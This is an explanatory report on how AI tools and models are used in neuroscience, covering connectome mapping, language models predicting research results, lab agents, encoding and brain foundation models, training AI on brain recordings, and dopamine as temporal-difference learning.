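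Schons gives a more optimistic estimate in one place, $100 million and about five years for a mouse map, but elsewhere puts a first map in the low hundreds of millions. The lower figure also relies on two advances in preparing tissue. One swells the brain with a polymer until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. The other gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which show up as a colour code and make neighbouring cells easier to tell apart. Both improve the images, which makes neurons easier to trace by program, so chemistry could contribute as much as AI to a future drop in the price of connectomes.

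### Language models that predict results and run analyses

Neuroscientists began testing language models on neuroscience before they could trust them with an analysis. The best-known test is BrainBench, described by Luo and colleagues in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). They took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each that kept the background and methods but changed the result, for example by reporting that activity in a brain region fell when it had risen. The task was to pick the real abstract from each pair.

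Luo and colleagues gave the pairs to 171 neuroscience experts, who chose one version from each, and to a range of language models. For each model, the team measured how predictable each version was, word by word, and counted the more predictable one as the model's choice. The experts averaged 63% correct and the models 81%, where guessing would give 50%. Experts who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did only slightly better, at 66%. Extra training on two decades of neuroscience papers raised one model's score by about three percentage points.

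Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts from their training data, which could have explained the high scores. A high score doesn't show how useful the models would be in the laboratory, because choosing between two finished results is easier than thinking of an experiment or predicting its outcome without any options. The score also reflects how predictable neuroscience is. If many new results follow the pattern of old ones, a system trained on the literature can do well without understanding the brain.

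By 2026, researchers were using software agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the output over many steps, to write and run whole analyses. In October, researchers at OpenAI, the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research had 1,946 agents search existing results from mouse brains for leads to test in the laboratory. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that the agents finished in 32 minutes and that experts assessed a sample of their reports without knowing where they came from. According to the article, the study does not show a wider gain in scientific productivity. Such leads save time only if enough of them are right, which researchers have to establish by experiment.

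*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) examines more routine work. The agents have to build the software that turns raw data into a finding. The data come from experiments in which researchers use light to control neurons in flies. Experts need days to months to build some stages of this software, and the tasks are much larger than those in earlier tests of agents. The study's premise is that scientists care much more about whether the software gives correct results than about how it is written.

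In The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs*, a laboratory head describes their group's retreat in spring 2026, where some members used a coding agent to prototype a complex analysis they had long wanted. It took them less than a day. The speed unsettled the rest of the group, and over the following months the group agreed on a policy. Members must themselves do the work that builds core skills, such as framing questions and building models. They must also write separate scripts to check an agent's output, because asking the agent to check itself is not enough.

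The policy targets a failure that is harder to notice than a merged neuron. The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists vibe code* warns that laboratories may trust an analysis they do not understand because an AI produced it quickly and it looks sophisticated. Its example is spike sorting, in which a program works out which of many nearby neurons produced each electrical pulse an electrode picks up. This used to require expertise in signal processing, but now anyone who can describe their experiment can have an AI write the program. A researcher without that expertise may not notice if the program assigns pulses to the wrong cells, and every later result will contain the error.

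One way to reduce the risk is to give the AI a problem whose answers a computer can score. The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI* describes a laboratory that wrote a fixed scoring program and let an AI propose solutions to a puzzle about the mouse visual cortex. The standard equations for how single neurons respond to the angle of a line did not match the more complex pattern found across the whole population. The AI could propose any number of wrong answers, since the scoring program would reject them. But few neuroscience questions come with a scoring program, and writing one requires knowing what a good answer would look like.

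### Methods and ideas

AI has given neuroscience a great deal in this area, but nearly all of it is method. One way to tell a method from an idea is to ask whether many patient people could have reached the same finding without the tool. If so, the tool supplied labour and the idea came from elsewhere. People traced the first worm connectome by hand over 16 years, and the result is the same kind of map as the fly connectomes that networks traced. A team of students clicking on paws could produce the same table of coordinates as DeepLabCut. Training on everyday photographs helps the network find a paw, but it doesn't explain how the mouse's brain controls the paw.

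A theory borrowed from machine learning fails this test. When neuroscientists interpreted the activity of dopamine neurons as the error signal of temporal-difference learning, they gained an explanation that extra labour would not have given them. The same is true when they use an artificial network as a model of the brain.

Agents are harder to classify. An agent that writes code to a researcher's specification supplies a method. If an agent proposes a new equation for how neurons respond, and the equation holds up, it has supplied an idea about the brain. But that idea came from using AI to search brain data and need not resemble anything in AI, so it should not be counted as evidence that the brain works like a neural network.

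The distinction also affects how to interpret the reversed flow, because a field can depend heavily on another for its tools and still produce findings that the other lacks. Engineers build the telescopes that astronomers depend on, for example, but they do not learn what is in the sky by building them.

### How much more data and analysis there is

What people expected of earlier tools is a useful check on claims about new ones. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) reviews a 2014 collection of essays, many by people who planned or ran the large brain projects of the time. The Allen Institute in Seattle promised and delivered catalogues of the brain's cell types, their connections and their responses to images and sounds. The data are free to download.

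The European Union's Human Brain Project, which had a billion euros and ten years, did much worse. Its most prominent aim was to simulate rodent and human brains. Mineault blames poor management and inflated promises, but also the decision to concentrate on simulation when many of the instruments for measuring the necessary details did not exist. Tools for collecting data were far more successful over the same decade, sometimes by a different route than their supporters had proposed. Mineault also thinks that most of the field's analysis tools are still similar to those of 2014, so AI may have improved analysis more recently than it improved mapping.

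The increase in finished wiring maps is the easiest change to see. In 2020 the largest map of a fly's brain covered about 25,000 neurons, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. In October 2024 FlyWire, a consortium that had been correcting an AI's segmentation of a female fly's brain since 2019, published a map of 139,255 neurons. The male fly's map, with about 166,000 neurons, followed in September 2026. Together the two flies have about 100 times as many neurons as all ten worms mapped since 1986. Nobody could have traced so many cells by hand, so these maps depended on machine learning, but each map still took years of human checking.

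Mammals are much further behind. The largest project with a finished set of images covers about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that the project's proofreaders had made 1,046,656 edits by September 2024. Some cells were much more complete than others because each research group had corrected the ones it needed. Schons counts ten more species with substantial amounts of tissue imaged but not yet proofread, which makes the images largely unusable for modelling. Faster proofreading could therefore make a backlog of images usable.

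AI has contributed less to recording living brains. In the 1980s researchers could record about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements in total. They can now record a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements. Most of that growth came from better electrodes, fluorescent proteins and microscopes. Machine learning helps afterwards, by sorting the signals and matching them to behaviour. Recording every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second would need another 700-fold increase. Schons doesn't expect this in the near term, although many experts think proofreading is close to being solved.

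These figures cannot be combined into a single growth rate for neuroscience, because maps, recordings and analyses are different things. Judging by them, AI seems to have raised output most where the images already existed and only needed sorting. Writing software is also getting faster, and work that took weeks or months can now sometimes be done in a day. Experiments on living animals have sped up less. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across all the steps needed for an emulation, since many of them involve handling tissue and take as long as the chemistry requires.

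Money and equipment also limit this work. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) profiles Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images used to map the female fly's brain and who now wants to make its imaging technology available across biology. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure to scan a whole one by 2033.

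## Artificial networks as models of the brain, and brain recordings as training data for AI

To learn anything from a brain recording, researchers have to relate it to what the person or animal was seeing, hearing or doing at the time. Many now do this with artificial networks that engineers built for other purposes, such as labelling photographs or continuing a text. The network then serves as a model of part of the brain, which is a deeper kind of borrowing from AI than using it to trace neurons or track paws. Brain recordings could also help improve AI, because engineers can train a network to match the brain's activity more closely and check whether it then performs its task better.

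### How an encoding model works

An encoding model predicts recorded brain activity from a stimulus, often by way of an artificial network's internal activity. Many use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood as an indirect sign of how active each voxel, or small cube of brain tissue, is. Researchers build and test such a model in five steps:

1. A volunteer listens to several hours of stories in the scanner, which measures every voxel about once every two seconds.
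2. The researchers run the same stories through a language model and save the activity of its internal units at each moment.
3. For each voxel, they fit a regression, which finds the weighted sum of the network's units that best matches the voxel's activity. The network itself does not change.
4. They use those weights to predict the voxel's response to a story they had held back, and calculate the correlation between the prediction and the recording.
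5. They compare that correlation with the noise ceiling, an estimate of what a perfect model would score.

In step 3, the weights w are usually the ones that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where y is the voxel's activity over time, X holds the network's activity at the same moments (shifted by a few seconds, because blood flow lags behind the neurons) and λ sets a penalty on large weights. A network can have thousands of units, so without the penalty the regression would fit the noise in the training stories and fail on new ones.

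The ceiling is below 1 because a brain responds a little differently each time it hears the same story, and the scanner adds noise. Researchers can estimate the ceiling by playing one story several times and measuring how well the responses agree. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.3 with a voxel's responses, and the ceiling for that voxel is 0.6, the model has reached half of the attainable correlation. But the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the model explains 0.09 of the variance out of a possible 0.36, which is a quarter. A paper could report the same result as 0.3, 50% or 25%.

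A high score means that a weighted sum of the network's units predicts the voxel's activity well. The brain may still produce that activity in a different way.

### From borrowed networks to brain foundation models

In 2008 Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University predicted fMRI responses to nouns such as "celery" from how often each noun appeared near 25 common verbs in a large collection of text. Given two nouns it had not seen and their scans, the model matched them correctly 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Deep networks later replaced such word counts. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that the better a network classified objects, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in a late visual area of the monkey brain, even though the networks were not trained on neural data. The best network explained about half of the explainable variance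 in those responses.

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues extended this to language in 2021 with 43 language models. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain responses better, and on one fMRI dataset the best model explained nearly all of the explainable variance. A public leaderboard called Brain-Score now ranks networks by how well they predict neural recordings. The Transmitter's *Trading places* treats the leaderboard as a sign that neuroscience is becoming a predictive discipline.

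In these studies, the researchers took an already trained network and fitted only the regression. A brain foundation model is instead a large network trained on many brain recordings to predict activity in new subjects or conditions. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built one for the mouse visual cortex in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) followed with a far larger dataset from the same part of the brain in *OmniMouse*, a project led from Stanford and Göttingen. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, Meta's foundation model of the human brain.

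| Model | Training recordings | Test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | About 66,000 neurons in 8 mice, over 900 minutes | New mice watching new videos, after less than 30 minutes of data from each | Over 0.65, after dividing by the noise ceiling |
| OmniMouse (Willeke and colleagues) | 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice, 323 sessions | Held-out recordings from seven of the same mice, given the video and the preceding second of activity | 0.34, with no correction for noise |
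| TRIBE v2 (d'Ascoli and colleagues) | 452 hours of fMRI from 25 people | 176 new people watching film clips | Nearly 0.4 with the group's average response |

The scores in the last column are not comparable. Willeke and colleagues count all the noise in a single recording against OmniMouse, which scores 0.34, while Wang and colleagues divide the noise out of the earlier mouse model's score of 0.65. On the scale of the worked example, 0.65 of the attainable correlation is about 42% of the explainable variance. TRIBE v2 predicts an average over many people, which is an easier target because much of the noise cancels. Its prediction was about twice as close to that average as the median volunteer's own scan, which is evidence both that the model is good and that a single scan is noisy.

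Comparisons within each study are more informative. To model a new mouse, Wang and colleagues froze the shared part of their network, which they call the core, and fitted only the smaller parts that handle the animal's viewing angle, its behaviour and each neuron's preferences. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than 60 minutes of recording to score above 0.65. The shared core also helped with types of stimuli it had not been trained on. After being fitted to 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching ordinary video, the model predicted responses to drifting stripes with a score above 0.55. The single-mouse models needed over an hour of such recordings to reach that score. So part of what the network learned about vision was common to different mice.

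Willeke and colleagues tested whether bigger networks or more recordings would do more to improve predictions of neurons' activity. Accuracy rose until the network had 80 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and barely improved at 300 million, but adding recordings kept improving it. In language modelling, by contrast, enormous datasets have let developers gain a great deal from larger networks. More data also helped in humans, where TRIBE v2's accuracy rose by roughly equal steps each time the team multiplied the hours of fMRI, with no sign of levelling off.

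TRIBE v2 also shows how much this field takes from AI. It uses three existing AI networks, one of them a Llama language model, to turn video, sound and text into numbers, and trains a further network to combine these into a prediction for the whole brain. Combining them improved accuracy most where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, by up to 50% over the best single type of input. A competing model, *RABBiT* (2026), predicts brain responses to speech alone. Its comparison with TRIBE v2 used recordings from volunteers who had only listened to stories, so TRIBE v2 was given a blank in place of video. TRIBE v2 had been trained to handle missing inputs, but it was still tested without one of the three it can use.

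Stanford's Digital Brain Project plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That would be about 140 hours per person, compared with an average of 18 for the people whose recordings Meta used to train TRIBE v2. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments that combine high-resolution fMRI with magnetic sensors that track activity by the millisecond. The volunteers will describe scenes and make memory judgements as well as watch. The team hopes that a model constrained by both kinds of recording will resolve finer detail than either kind alone, perhaps rivalling implanted electrodes. It calls this a hypothesis and has no results yet.

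### High scores for the wrong reasons

An encoding model can score well because of how researchers split the data. Brain activity changes slowly, so two scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If researchers assign sentences to the training and test sets at random, many test sentences will come right before or after a training sentence from the same passage. A model can then do well just by predicting that each response will resemble the one next to it.

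Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this had happened. They re-examined three datasets that Schrimpf's team had used, focusing on one in which people read short passages in a scanner. When the sentences were randomly shuffled, a feature that recorded only which sentences were close together in time outperformed the language models and accounted for most of the variance they had explained. Feghhi and colleagues then removed this shortcut by keeping whole stretches of the experiment apart. Sentence length and position in the passage now explained everything that an untrained language model could. For trained models, these two features and a fixed list of word meanings explained most of the score. Only a small remainder depended on how the words fitted together in context, which is what language models are supposed to capture well.

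*Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a brain-imaging study of sentences whose meaning depends on word order, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The study suggests that language models also differ from human brains in how they organise these meanings. An encoding model could miss this difference, because most of the words in ordinary stories can predict brain activity whatever order they come in.

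A harder test is whether a model can control neurons' firing, not just predict it. Researchers have the model design images that should raise or lower a neuron's firing by chosen amounts, then show them to a monkey while recording from its brain. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models that seemed equally good at prediction differed on this test. The designed images can be very different from the ordinary photographs on which the models had tied, so a model that matched the brain only on those photographs is more likely to fail.

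### Whether a model that predicts the brain explains it

On 11 November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and Patrick Mineault, whose review of past brain projects was discussed earlier. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they debated whether a model's success at predicting neural activity brings scientists any closer to explaining it, and whether they would need to model the body as well. Neuroscientists are divided. Several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that these models will keep improving with more brain data, and Meta, Stanford and the implant company Neuralink all released or began building such models in 2026.

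Neuroscientists have had models that both predict and explain. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's four-variable equations for a neuron's electrical pulse. The equations predicted the pulse's shape and explained it as the result of sodium entering the cell quickly and potassium leaving slowly. The article contrasts them with AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but gives no explanation a person can reason from. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises a similar doubt about whether anyone will be able to compress a model with so many parameters into a description like Newton's laws. People can use those laws to explain why someone on a spinning chair speeds up when they pull their arms in.

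Supporters reply that researchers can experiment on a good predictive model. They can show it any number of images and remove its parts one at a time, even after the animal has died. Wang and colleagues measured which angles, directions and positions their simulated neurons responded to, and compared the results with measurements from about 30,000 real neurons. D'Ascoli and colleagues repeated classic brain-imaging experiments on TRIBE v2. When they gave it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, it predicted activity in the areas that neuroscientists already associate with each. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) argues that researchers should treat AI models much as biologists treat flies or mice, perturbing and modifying them to learn about the brain.

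Reproducing known results shows that a model could save scanner time, for example by letting researchers try out an experiment on it before recruiting volunteers. It is weaker evidence that the model explains the brain, because the model might have learned the patterns in the data without making them any clearer. Better evidence would be a new finding that came from the model and then held up in a real brain. Researchers already look for such findings on a small scale, by using a model to design an image that should excite a certain neuron and then showing it to the animal. This tells them what the neuron prefers, but they still have to work out why a brain would need such a neuron. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether an explanation has to be short enough for a person to hold in mind. If it does, OmniMouse is not an explanation, though it could help somebody find one.

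D'Ascoli and colleagues concede that a fundamental limitation of their model, TRIBE v2, is that it treats the brain as a passive observer. Two years before the debate, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues had argued in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) that a model that only predicts future brain activity leaves out the loop in which the brain moves the body, the body changes its surroundings, and the surroundings change what the senses take in.

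When Wang and colleagues removed the part of their system that handles running and pupil size, accuracy fell by only 2.8%. This doesn't show that the loop matters little, because the experiment had already removed most of the loop by showing the mice videos that played the same way whatever they did.

### Adding recordings to an AI system's training

*How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow, 2026) points out that engineers can train a network on brain recordings without a detailed understanding of the brain that produced them. AI developers therefore need not wait for neuroscientists to agree on what counts as an explanation. Training on brain recordings is one form of return flow, meaning findings, data or methods from brain research that improve AI systems after AI has taken the lead. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) also lists better AI systems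 among the hoped-for benefits, alongside advances in neuroscience and medicine.

Engineers call the error that they reduce in training the loss. To use brain recordings, they add a second term to it:

total loss = task loss + α × brain loss.

The task loss might count the photographs the network labels wrongly. The brain loss measures how far the network's internal activity is from the recorded activity, and α sets how much weight that loss gets. If α is zero, the network trains on the task alone. If α is too large, the network may match the recorded activity well but do the task badly.

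Engineers commonly calculate the brain loss in one of two ways. They can attach a regression like the one in an encoding model and penalise the network for predicting the neurons' responses badly, but let training change the network as well as the regression. Or they can compare patterns of similarity between responses. If a mouse's neurons respond alike to two photographs and differently to a third, the loss falls when the network's units do the same. This second method doesn't require pairing particular units with particular neurons. Either way, the finished system needs no brain recordings.

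### Image recognition

Most experiments of this kind have tried to make image recognition more robust. Networks can fail on pictures that people find easy, especially adversarial examples, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* shows a photograph of a chihuahua that a network labels correctly. Adding noise too faint for a person to notice makes the network confidently label the dog a microwave. Animals' visual systems seem to resist such tricks, so a network trained to imitate them might too.

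Mineault and colleagues collected results from experiments that added neural recordings to a network's training:

| Recordings | Test | Gain in accuracy over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons, mouse primary visual cortex | Small greyscale photographs with random noise | 12.9% to 22.5% |
| 188 neurons, late visual area of macaques | Adversarial changes to pictures like those used in training | 13.3% to 20.9% |
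| The same 188 neurons | Adversarial changes to pictures of a different kind | 9.6% to 11.1% |
| 458 neurons, primary visual cortex of macaques | Small photographs with various corruptions | 9.0% |

These gains look large, particularly for so few neurons, but most of the experiments measured them against an ordinary network. An engineer who wanted robustness would use adversarial training, which trains the network on altered pictures. Mineault and colleagues say that comparison with adversarial training is the one that matters for safety, and they made it in a simulation. They used an already robust artificial network in place of the brain, and trained a second network to learn a simple classification task from it. With the smallest training set, the ordinary method gave 45% accuracy under attack. Also matching the robust network's internal activity raised this to 62%, but adversarial training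 reached 68%. Adding activity matching to adversarial training gained at most one more percentage point, and the researchers estimate that engineers could gain as much by roughly doubling the computing power.

The simulation's conditions were also favorable to brain data, because the researchers could read every unit of the artificial "brain" without error. When they repeated the test on photographs and added noise to the readings, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. They suggest that an encoding model could clean up real recordings before an engineer trains on them, but they still call the direct route from neural data to robustness "rather narrow".

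Some of the measured gain may have nothing to do with the brain. Lewis and colleagues note that imitating a recording can act as a general restraint on a network, much as adding noise or blurring the pictures would. Noise and blurring both make it harder for the network to rely on fine details that an attacker could alter. In their mathematical model, even recordings of neurons that respond to nothing relevant to the task can improve results slightly. A careful experiment therefore needs a control network trained on artificial recordings that have the same statistics as the real ones but no connection to the pictures. Any improvement the control network also shows did not come from what the neurons represent.

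### Speech and language

For language, the usual method is brain-tuning, which means training a finished AI model further so that its internal activity matches recorded brain activity. In 2024, Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva brain-tuned three families of speech model using fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. According to Mineault and colleagues, the tuned models predicted activity in brain areas concerned with meaning better than before, and relied less on simple features of the sound. They also improved at tasks that draw on meaning, including speech recognition and telling types of sentence apart, and did at least as well as before on tasks about individual speech sounds.

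Any further training on speech might help a speech model, so Moussa's team also tuned copies on scrambled recordings, in which the brain activity no longer matched the story being played. These copies did not show the same benefits, which makes it more likely that the brain data contributed something. However, Lewis and colleagues describe the gains across this kind of research as often small and difficult to interpret.

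In another experiment, a team tuned audio models on brain recordings from people watching about 50 hours of the television series *Friends*, and preliminary results suggested that the models improved on other tasks. A different team tuned large language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, though Mineault and colleagues suggest that this team may have had too little data.

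### How much brain data is worth

Lewis and colleagues offer a way to put a value on recordings. Let ε be the error of a system trained on n_B brain samples and n_T ordinary task examples, such as labelled pictures. The exchange rate ρ is the number that makes

ε(n_B, n_T) = ε(0, n_T + ρ·n_B).

Each brain sample reduces the error by as much as ρ more task examples would. Suppose a set of recordings reduces it by as much as 1,000 more labelled pictures would (an invented figure). A developer with 4,000 pictures would otherwise need 5,000 to do as well, so the recordings save 20% of the labelling. For a developer with a million pictures, they save about 0.1%.

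The exchange rate depends on how noisy the recordings are, how hard the task is to learn directly and how much the neurons respond to the features the task requires. The rate falls as recordings accumulate, and their total value levels off unless the match between brain and task is perfect. Lewis and colleagues also found that the benefit comes from what the brain ignores. If a neuron's response stays the same when some feature of a picture changes, the network can learn to disregard that feature too. This helps when the feature is irrelevant to the task, but an adversary who knows what the network ignores may be able to make it perform worse than it would have without the recordings.

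Cost also limits when brain recordings are worth collecting. In a version of the model with settings that favoured brain data, recordings stopped being worthwhile once a brain sample cost 20 times as much as a labelled example. The model assumes that brains and tasks are linear, and neither is, so this threshold should not be taken literally. But experiments so far fit the general result that recordings are most useful in small amounts and where ordinary data are scarce.

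Meta trained its largest Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. OmniMouse's dataset, among the largest ever made from single neurons, has about 150 billion tokens, one-hundredth as many, and each is a reading of one neuron at one moment. The dataset covers 2.3 million neurons sampled 6 to 14 times a second, which works out to between one and three hours of recording per neuron. Many of the readings are also redundant, because thousands of neurons were responding to the same video.

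Human recordings are scarce too. Mineault and colleagues counted around 100,000 hours of neural data in public archives, a figure that the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* repeats. By comparison, OpenAI had already trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio by 2022. The largest share of the neural data, by time, comes from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients, whom doctors often monitor continuously for a week, rather than from people doing tasks that a developer would want to teach an AI.

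Brain recordings would be more useful if they gave developers information they could not get more easily by observing behaviour. Mineault and colleagues compared how fast each source conveys information. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second, and one estimate puts the limit for many other kinds of behaviour at about 10. Systems that read speech or handwriting from implanted electrodes have reached roughly 7 to 13 bits a second, and fMRI roughly 3 to 7. A person who talks or types can therefore supply as much information as a person in a scanner. The number of neurons that researchers can image at once has been doubling about every 1.6 years, which will ease the shortage, but the number they can record with electrodes doubles only about every five years.

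### Brain data as a route to safer AI

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* argues that this research could be worth doing even if it does little for performance. NeuroAI is research that uses brains to improve AI, or AI systems to explain brains. The paper's fifteen writers include Andreas Tolias, a senior member of both mouse-model teams. They start from the observation that people usually cope with unfamiliar situations and cooperate. Because people also wage war and favour their own group, the writers want to identify and reproduce only the useful properties.

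They connect brain data to safety in three ways. The data might make AI more robust to unexpected inputs. It might also help with specification, which means getting a system to do what people intend rather than what they literally asked for. And neuroscientists' methods for studying brains might help engineers check what is happening inside an AI system.

The argument for brain-tuning is that behaviour shows what a person decided, while a recording may show something of how they decided it. A system trained only on decisions can learn a shortcut that gives the same answers in training but fails elsewhere. Recordings could help most where people cannot put their judgement into words, as when a driver avoids an accident, or where what they say differs from what they think. Mineault and colleagues' examples include intent, malice, deceit and moral judgement. These cases also have the least evidence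 behind them, and the experiment on moral decisions is the one that found nothing.

The writers say that they prefer approaches that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability", but safety and capability are hard to separate. In their own simulation, matching the robust network's activity improved accuracy on ordinary examples as well as altered ones. Brain-tuning improved speech recognition, which is a commercial product. Robustness is itself a capability, because customers will pay more for a robot or a car that copes with unfamiliar conditions. Some of the proposals would do more to increase capability. One is to train a language model to produce hidden "brain tokens" as it reasons, imitating a person working through a hard problem. The writers note that supervising a model's reasoning step by step has already improved its mathematics. Another proposal is to build simulations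 of whole brains and bodies from recordings and behaviour, which they describe as a possible alternative path to highly capable AI.

Using neuroscience methods to inspect an AI system is easier to separate from making it more capable, because inspection need not change the system. An engineer could also use brain recordings to train a separate monitor, for instance one that recognises deceit, without changing the system being monitored. A useful test of brain-tuning itself would compare the safety of two systems that do equally well on ordinary tasks, only one of which has learned from brain data. If the tuned system were safer, the gain could not be a by-product of greater ability.

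For now, neither effect of brain-tuning is big enough to matter much. Larger gains in safety would probably require longer and cleaner recordings from people doing the same tasks that the AI system has to learn. According to Lewis and colleagues, brain data would also improve capability most under these conditions.

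## Hypotheses about the brain that came from machine learning

Some neuroscientists take an algorithm that engineers wrote for a computer and propose that a certain group of neurons carries it out. Researchers who only fit an artificial network to brain recordings don't have to claim that the brain works the same way. To test the proposal, neuroscientists have to match each quantity in the algorithm to something they can measure, such as a neuron's firing rate. Then they look for a situation in which the algorithm and competing explanations predict different results. They have taken this approach furthest with dopamine.

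### Temporal difference learning and dopamine

In temporal difference (TD) learning, a system keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward it can expect from each state it might be in. When it moves from one state to the next, it calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state).

Here r is any reward just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected, and the system raises its estimate for the state it just left. If δ is negative, it lowers the estimate.

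Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable times and juice worth 10 units follows a short wait later. Let γ be 0.9. An untrained system predicts no reward, so V is 0 everywhere. After training, V is 10 during the wait and 9 at the tone, but 0 before the tone, because nothing signals when it will come.

| Moment | δ before learning | δ after learning | δ after learning, if the juice fails to come |
|---|---|---|---|
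| The tone sounds | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1 | 8.1 |
| The wait begins | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| The juice is due | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

The error moves from the juice to the tone in stages. If the system corrects half of each error, the first drop of juice raises the value of the wait to 5. On the second trial, an error of 4.5 already occurs when the wait begins, which raises the value of the tone. On the third trial, the tone produces an error.

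*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) proposed that dopamine neurons signal δ. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in those monkey experiments followed the pattern in the table. Their firing increased when an unexpected reward or a cue for one appeared, stayed the same when a fully expected reward arrived, and decreased when an expected reward failed to come.

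Better evidence came from an experiment that created an artificial error. A rat that already knows that one cue predicts a reward learns little about a second cue presented alongside it, an effect called blocking. In the formula, the first cue already accounts for the reward, so δ is zero and no learning occurs. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to switch on rats' dopamine neurons at the moment of the expected reward, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

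Blocking was also one of the discoveries that led to the algorithm. Leon Kamin demonstrated it in the 1960s, and in 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained it with a model in which animals learn in proportion to their surprise. Their model treated each trial as a single event, and Sutton and Barto extended the idea to continuous time. According to an autobiographical chapter published by the Society for Neuroscience (2022), Schultz also used concepts from animal learning theory to study reward neurons. The idea of a prediction error therefore passed from psychology to computer science and back to the study of animals. An essay in The Transmitter on the history of NeuroAI describes reinforcement learning as a success in both directions.

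### The challenge from retrospective learning

A TD system learns what follows a cue. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals learn instead what came before a reward. The two can be very different. If a tone sounds 100 times and sugar follows 10 of the tones, but sugar never arrives without one, the chance of sugar after a tone is 10%, while the chance that a tone preceded the sugar is 100%. An animal that has learned the backward association can work out the forward one with Bayes' rule:

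P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) ÷ P(cue).

With the numbers above, this gives 1 × 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests to tell the theories apart. In one, they gave drops of sugar water at random, 12 seconds apart on average, to mice that had never been in an experiment. The first drops should be the most surprising, so TD learning predicts that the dopamine response will shrink a little as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. Instead, it grew in every mouse. In another test, they permanently lengthened the wait between a tone and the sugar from 3 seconds to 9. The mice adjusted the timing of their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone hardly changed, although γ should have made a later reward count for less.

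In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defended TD learning with an experiment on 30 mice. They first taught the mice that water followed a certain odour 75% of the time. One group then also received unannounced water between trials. Another group received the same extra water, but a different odour announced it. A simple retrospective measure gives the same result for both groups, because the first odour preceded the same share of rewards in each. Yet only the group given unannounced water licked less at the first odour, and its dopamine response to that odour fell further than the other group's.

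TD learning can explain the difference if the gap between trials counts as a state with its own value. Unannounced water makes the gap more valuable, so the odour is a smaller improvement on it. In the worked example, if V before the tone rose from 0 to 3 and the other values stayed the same, the error at the tone would fall from 8.1 to 5.1. When an odour announces the extra water, the mouse has less reason to expect water in the gap, so the gap gains less value.

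This explanation depends on how the modeller divides the experiment into states. A version of TD learning with no states for the gap predicted no change in either group, and a version that tracked time perfectly through the gap predicted a drop in both. The theory is hard to refute when the modeller can choose the states so freely. Qian and colleagues partly answered this objection by training artificial networks on TD errors and letting them form their own states, which were similar to those in the best handmade model. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), interpreted the results as reaffirming TD learning against the recent challenges.

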